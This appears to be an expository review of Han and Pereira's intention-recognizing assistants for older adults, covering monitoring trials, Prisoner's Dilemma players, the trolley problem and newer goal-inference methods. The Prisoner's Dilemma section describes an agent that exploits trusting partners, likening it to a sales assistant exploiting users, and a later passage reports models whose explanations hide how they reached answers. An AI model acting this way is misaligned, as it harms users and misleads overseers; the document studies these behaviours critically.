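Han and Pereira offer two partial answers. The first is for the assistant to check its guess by asking, "is this (...) what you mean?" This suits the search for a drink, where a mistake delays the woman by a few seconds. It is less useful with a stranger in the street or someone who is hiding her intention.

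The second is that the assistant should explain its suggestions, which it could do by keeping a record of the rules and preferences that led it to accept or reject each option. The woman could then learn that it had excluded coffee because of her blood pressure. But the record wouldn't tell her why the system inferred that she was thirsty, because it covers only the choice of drink. In 2009, Pereira and Han listed explanations as future work. They also proposed showing the user all the solutions, labelled with the preferences that ranked them, so that she could make the final choice, which would be a better safeguard than an explanation alone.

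*Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (2025) distinguishes several kinds of autonomy that an assistant can support or undermine. Goal-oriented autonomy is the ability to use the assistant for one's own ends, and control autonomy is the ability to configure it to one's preferences. The drinks program supports goal-oriented autonomy reasonably well, since it starts from what the woman wants, but it does badly on control autonomy because she cannot change the scores or the order of the rules.

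Privacy raises a similar question about control. *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?* (2026) describes a system in which a language model turns data from home sensors into a daily summary for a relative. In a trial with one older adult and one family member, the researchers generated each summary an hour before the agreed delivery time and gave the older adult a simple way to control what was sent. Han and Pereira's proposed alerts to carers include no such step. There might be no time for it in an emergency, but there would be time for it with most of what happens in a living room.

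### Trials with older adults

Han and Pereira assumed that perception would work and left use in real homes for later, so evidence about how older people respond to this kind of help has to come from other systems. The systems in recent trials mostly detect changes in routine or hold conversations, so the trials show whether such help is useful but not whether a program can infer intentions at home.

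The burden of alerts is clearest in a study of 48 low-income older adults in the US Pacific Northwest. For *A Community-in-the-Loop Approach to Smart Home Monitoring for Aging in Place*, Fritz, Nguyen-Truong and colleagues (2026) installed motion sensors in participants' homes, nearly always for six months. Handwritten rules compared each person's behaviour with their usual routine and sent an alert when, for example, someone hadn't gone out for two days. If neither the participant nor a chosen friend or relative replied, a community health worker followed up.

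The system produced 4,719 alerts, and 93% of them required no action. Many of these may have correctly detected a harmless change, so 93% isn't quite a false-alarm rate, but someone still had to check them. Participants answered fewer than 2% of the emails and about 8% of the text messages, and health workers did most of the work. Health workers and nurses contacted participants 1,060 times and intervened 72 times, often with simple advice about rest or drinking enough. One participant asked that her support person stop receiving alerts because "I don't want to alarm her!" Another had symptoms but took the absence of an alert as a sign that she was well.

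The 33 participants who rated the system still liked it, giving it an average of 8.7 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it, although they much preferred a phone call to an automated message. These ratings leave out the 15 people who withdrew, some of them because the system felt invasive. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether monitoring improved anyone's health.

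Two randomized trials tested that more directly and found little effect. In Australia, *Impact of the Smarter Safer Homes Solution on Quality of Life* (Lu, Silvera-Tawil and colleagues, 2025) compared usual care with and without sensors that tracked daily activities. The researchers analysed 130 of the 195 people who had enrolled. After six months, the monitored group scored 0.045 higher on a measure of quality of life related to social care, a little over half the 0.08 difference the trial was designed to detect. At 12 months the difference was no longer statistically significant, and the researchers found no significant effect on depression or on the ability to manage daily tasks.

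In Canada, Donelle, Hiebert and colleagues (2025), in *Passive Remote Monitoring Technologies' Influence on Home Care Clients' Ability to Stay*, tested whether monitoring kept home-care patients out of long-term care. They studied 313 pairs of patients and caregivers, about a third of whom received sensors that sent alerts to the caregiver. In Ontario, the rate of admission was 30% lower with monitoring, but the result was compatible with anything from a 70% reduction to a 40% increase. In Nova Scotia, the rate was slightly higher with monitoring, and the estimate was even less certain. The researchers had planned to recruit 480 pairs, and the pandemic disrupted both this trial and the Australian one. The results therefore don't rule out a useful benefit.

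Assistants that talk to people have produced some better results. *Smart speaker intervention improves mental health, diabetes control in older adults* (epocrates, 2026) summarizes a randomized trial in which 112 people aged 65 or over with type 2 diabetes received either usual care or a voice assistant at home for 12 weeks. Those with the assistant scored 1.46 points lower on a 20-point scale of mental distress, and their blood sugar control improved. Participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected how they rated their distress.

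The evidence on companion robots is mixed. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* covers a two-month study of 60 older adults living alone. The half who received a care robot improved in loneliness and depression compared with the others. In another study it reviews, some groups who used a robot called Hyodol became less lonely and depressed, but the changes were not statistically significant. *A five−case series of 18−month home use of a conversational companion robot* reports on five women aged 85 to 90 with mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis. Their scores on psychological scales did not improve consistently, but four of the five wanted to keep using the robot.

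Newer assistants are closer to what Han and Pereira had in mind, but researchers have only begun to test them. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) describes a three-day test of an assistant that adapts its healthy-living advice to the user. The test had no comparison group and didn't measure health. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (2026) describes Robin, which runs on smart speakers in the apartments of older people living independently in an assisted living community. Its designers want it to consider context and start conversations itself, but the deployment is still at an early stage.

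## What does this work offer to AI that understands human goals?

Han and Pereira did not present their assistant as a contribution to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. In the chapter that joins the recognizer to Evolution Prospection, they don't include alignment among the fields where they might apply the system next, which are understanding stories, software interfaces, traffic monitoring, assisted living, military settings and moral reasoning.

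Their later remarks come a little closer. Pereira, Han and Lopes (2021), in *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals*, review their simulations of how cooperation evolves and suggest that the results may help people who design "moral machines" able to recognize intentions. They also mention the "value alignment" problem, but connect it with guilt. In their simulations, a guilt-prone player counts its own wrongs and, once the count reaches a threshold, apologizes or punishes itself, which lowers its payoff. Players who did this whatever their partners did lost out to players without guilt. Cooperation spread only when players took account of whether their partners felt guilt too. Pereira and colleagues propose that designers could build something similar into artificial agents to bring their behaviour into line with human expectations.

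The link between the elder-care system and alignment is later readers' interpretation. It rests mainly on how clearly Han and Pereira's programs separate working out what someone wants from deciding whether to help.

### Recognizing a goal and adopting it

Two rules in the same chapter show the separation:

on_observe(help_achieve_goal(G)) ← friend(P), has_intention(P, G)

on_observe(prevent_achieve_goal(G)) ← opponent(P), has_intention(P, G)

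The first rule has the program try to help person P if P is a friend and intends G. The second has it try to stop P if P is an opponent. A third rule lets the program simply benefit from what P is about to do. To help, the program must make sure that one plan for reaching G can succeed, while to obstruct, it must block at least one step in every plan that might work.

The crow from Aesop's fable illustrates obstruction. Once she recognizes that the fox wants her cheese, she adopts the goal of not losing it. She enjoys singing, so she eats the cheese first and then sings. If she looks further ahead and sees that her children will be hungry, she hides the cheese instead and still sings.

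The recognizer does the same job in both rules. Whether the program helps or thwarts a person depends on the facts friend(P) and opponent(P), which the designer supplies and the recognizer doesn't check. A more accurate recognizer would make the program better at both helping friends and thwarting opponents, so a high score on a recognition test is no evidence that a system will use its knowledge for the person's benefit. The drinks program has no friend condition. It helps the older woman because its designers wrote a rule that turns her intention into the program's goal.

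### A player that exploits trust

The separation matters more in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Intention-based Decision Making for Strategic Scenarios Dynamics via Computational Logic*, Han and Pereira describe two players that recognize intentions. The first predicts its partner's next move from the partner's recent moves, then cooperates if it expects cooperation and defects if it expects defection. Against a partner who always defects, it starts defecting after one round.

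The second player tries to recognize the partner's whole strategy and responds as follows:

| Partner's strategy | Response |
|---|---|
| Always defects | Defect |
| Always cooperates | Defect |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | Cooperate if both made the same move last time, otherwise defect |

In the last response, the player is matching the move it expects from its partner, which makes the response less odd than it looks. A win-stay-lose-shift partner cooperates after a round in which both players made the same move and defects after any other round.

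The second response is troubling. With the payoffs from Han and Pereira's recognition test, a player who defects against tit-for-tat earns 20 points in the first round and 10 in each later round, because the partner retaliates. Cooperating earns 15 points every round and is ahead from the third round. A partner who always cooperates never retaliates, so the player can take 20 points every round. Over ten rounds, the player would collect 200 points and the partner 50, whereas mutual cooperation would give each of them 150.

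Han and Pereira derived this rule from a dataset of earlier games. The player exploits a trusting partner because doing so earns it the most points, not because anyone programmed it to be malicious. It recognizes the partner's intention correctly, and the partner is worse off as a result. A commercial assistant designed to raise sales could treat its most trusting users the same way, though Han and Pereira don't draw that comparison.

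Pereira and colleagues report that intention recognition greatly increases cooperation in simulated populations, even when agents must give up some of their payoff to use it. Total cooperation can rise even while some unconditional cooperators do badly.

Two other features of this work are more reassuring. The second player moves only if it gives its partner's most likely strategy a probability above 0.7, and otherwise it can opt out of the game. Han also found that when intentions are hard to recognize, players can do well by proposing a commitment, an agreement to cooperate that penalizes anyone who breaks it. Combining commitments with intention recognition worked better than using either alone. The nearest equivalent for an assistant would be to agree with the user in advance on what it may do, instead of relying on its guesses.

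### Acting on an uncertain guess

A program that has accurately estimated how likely someone is to act in a certain way must still decide what to do. Han and Pereira give an example in which a player chooses between two options while its opponent chooses among three moves. They suggest that an intention recognizer could supply the probabilities of the opponent's moves.

| Opponent's move | Probability | Payoff from option 1 | Payoff from option 2 |
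|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 3 | 3 |
| Second | 0.4 | −1 | 5 |
| Third | 0.5 | 6 | 1 |

Option 1 has a higher expected payoff than option 2 (2.9 versus 2.8), but a cautious player who wants the best worst case will choose option 2, whose payoff is never below 1. Two players with the same beliefs about their opponent can therefore choose differently.

The expected payoffs are also so close that a small error in the probabilities changes which option is better. If the second move has a probability of 0.41 and the third 0.49, option 2 has the higher expected payoff, 2.84 against 2.83. Choosing the other option by mistake would lower the expected payoff by only 0.01, but it would expose the player to a loss that option 2 avoids. In a home, where the worst case might be a missed emergency or a needless call to the police, the designer's choice between these two decision rules could matter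 more than a modest gain in the recognizer's accuracy.

### Intention and permissibility

Han and Pereira also use intentions to judge whether an act is permissible. They model the principle of double effect, which permits harm as a foreseen side effect of a greater good but forbids it as an intended means to that good. In one of their cases, Hank can divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In another, Ian can stop the trolley by pushing a heavy man off a bridge. Most people in the studies that Han and Pereira cite accept the first act and reject the second, although both kill one person to save five.

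Their Bayesian network calculates the probability that a killing is intentional from two causes, whether the death is the means of saving the five and whether the person acting has a personal reason to kill. The probability is 1 if the death is the means, 0.6 if there is only a personal reason, and 0 if there is neither. The program forbids an act when this probability exceeds 0.95, then chooses the permitted option with the fewest deaths. Hank therefore throws the switch and Ian stands still. If Ian has a heavy rock beside him instead of a man, he pushes the rock.

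The hardest part of the judgment is deciding whether the death is a means, and the designers enter this by hand. Given that answer, the program applies the principle of double effect correctly, but it cannot work out the answer by watching Hank or Ian.

Han and Pereira then suppose there is an 85% chance that Hank wants the man on the side track dead. The probability of an intentional killing becomes 0.85 × 0.6 = 0.51. They conclude that this falls short of proof beyond reasonable doubt but is high enough to warrant further investigation. The program has no rule for investigating, so it still lets Hank throw the switch. Even certainty about his motive would raise the probability only to 0.6, so in this model no further evidence about his motive could make the act impermissible. That may be the right result, since throwing the switch saves five people whatever Hank feels.

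A courtroom version handles doubt better. A man has died on the track, Ian was on the bridge, and nobody saw a push. The program returns a guilty verdict if the probability that Ian pushed the man intentionally is above 0.95, and not guilty if it is below 0.6. Between those figures it returns no verdict, which Han and Pereira take to mean that more evidence is needed. If Ian was in a hurry and the bridge was slippery, the probability is 0.05, since he could have bumped into the man. If neither was true, it is 0.97. If the jury knows only that the bridge was dry, it is about 0.8, so the program returns no verdict.

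An assistant at home could use the same three ranges, acting on a very likely intention, ignoring an unlikely one and asking about anything in between. Its designers would still need to set the thresholds carefully. If the jury knows nothing about Ian's hurry or the state of the bridge, the tables give a probability of 0.597, so the program acquits him by a margin of 0.003 when it should ask for evidence.

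### Recognizing the strategies of language models

Han has since helped apply intention recognition to AI systems themselves. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on simulated games between players using the four strategies in the table above. The network identified the strategy correctly about 94% of the time when 5% of moves were errors. The researchers then applied it to ten-round games between language models, keeping only the games in which it gave one strategy a probability above 0.9. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, a 2026 study of a similar question, also cites Han's thesis, so this line of research is still active.

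Huynh and colleagues report that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, most often played win-stay-lose-shift (34.1%), followed by always cooperate (26.4%). It played always defect in 10.2% of cases, the lowest share among the four models. No strategy was clearly most common for Mistral Large, with shares between 19.7% and 29.9%.

The 94% applies to simulated players, whose strategies the researchers knew. For the language models, they had no known strategies to check against. They also say that the models' behaviour doesn't reflect genuine intentions. They use "behavioural intention" to mean a rule that links the moves so far to the next move, which requires much less than Bratman's idea of intention as a commitment to future action.

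Ten rounds may not be enough to identify a player's rule. Always cooperating, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift all produce the same moves if both players cooperate throughout. Huynh and colleagues therefore added handwritten rules that label each game with every strategy consistent with it, so one game can count towards several percentages. The ambiguity matters because Han and Pereira's second player would exploit a partner who always cooperates, but would cooperate with partners using the other two strategies. The obvious way to tell an unconditional cooperator from a tit-for-tat player is to defect and see whether the partner retaliates, but defecting already harms the partner.

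The percentages are best treated as rough. The results section reports a strong preference for win-stay-lose-shift in Llama 3.1, at 46.5%, but the conclusion describes the model as frequently defaulting to constant defection. Vietnamese prompts are also associated with defection in the main text but with unconditional cooperation in an appendix.

### Other ways to infer a goal

Researchers have developed several methods that need less handwritten knowledge than Han and Pereira's recognizer, but the result is usually harder for people to inspect.

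Inverse planning replaces the handwritten links between intentions and actions with a planner. In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) assume that people usually choose efficient ways to reach their goals. For each candidate goal, the program calculates how likely a roughly rational person with that goal would be to take the observed actions, then combines the result with the goal's prior probability.

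If someone rearranges the living room, the program can recalculate what a search for the book would look like without anyone writing new probabilities. It still needs a list of possible goals and a model of what each action does. A reader can inspect both, but the program's conclusions now come from comparing many possible plans instead of from one number in a table.

The assumption that people act efficiently is also risky when an older person has forgotten where she put her book. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) address this in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* by modelling people who plan only a few steps ahead and sometimes fail. Their program can recognize a goal from an unsuccessful attempt to reach it. Zhang and colleagues take a simpler approach, comparing a person's actions with the sequences that lead to "landmarks", such as a waypoint in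 a maze. Designers still have to choose the landmarks, and automating that choice is an open problem.

Assistance games deal directly with adoption. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues describe a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. The robot does well only if the person does, so it has a reason to learn what the person wants and to act cautiously while unsure. It would gain nothing by exploiting a trusting partner. In Han and Pereira's terms, the game defines everyone the robot serves as a friend.

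For years researchers could solve these games only in small examples. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build structures in the video game Minecraft, where there were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, too many for any designer to list. In a study with human players, the assistant reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building. But it estimates the goal with a neural network, which has no equivalent of the rule that excludes coffee because of high blood pressure. Its designers also have to model how people behave, and a poor model could lead the assistant to pursue the wrong goal.

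Language models offer the widest range of possible intentions, including ones no designer thought to list, and they can also use what the person says. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues combine a language model with inverse planning. The language model estimates how likely a person with a given plan would be to give a certain instruction, and the planner estimates how likely they would be to move as they did. The combination inferred goals more accurately than a language model alone or a planner that didn't use the instructions.

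A language model can also explain its answer, but the explanation may not describe how the model reached it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then leaned towards option A on new questions, and their step-by-step explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Han and Pereira's record of rules is much narrower, but it lists the rules that determined the choice.

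A combined system can keep some of this transparency. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to translate a problem into formal logic, and a conventional solver then derives the answer. Across five sets of reasoning problems, this performed 39% better on average than asking the same models directly and 18% better than asking them to reason step by step. A person can check every step the solver takes, although the translation may still be wrong.

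Han and Pereira say that their way of using intentions in decisions would work with any intention recognizer, so the recognizer could be a language model. The model could propose that the woman wants a drink and estimate how likely this is, while readable rules determine whether the system offers one, asks her first or does nothing. The designer would still have to write those rules.

There is also a limit to what any recognizer can infer. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that human intentions may be ambiguous even when a system has to act on them. The woman in the living room may not have decided whether she wants a book or a drink, in which case the assistant has no settled intention to find. The paper also argues that judging actions by their consequences is no easy alternative, because it requires an accurate model of an open-ended world. The drinks program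 can compare consequences only because its world contains just four drinks and a few scores for each.
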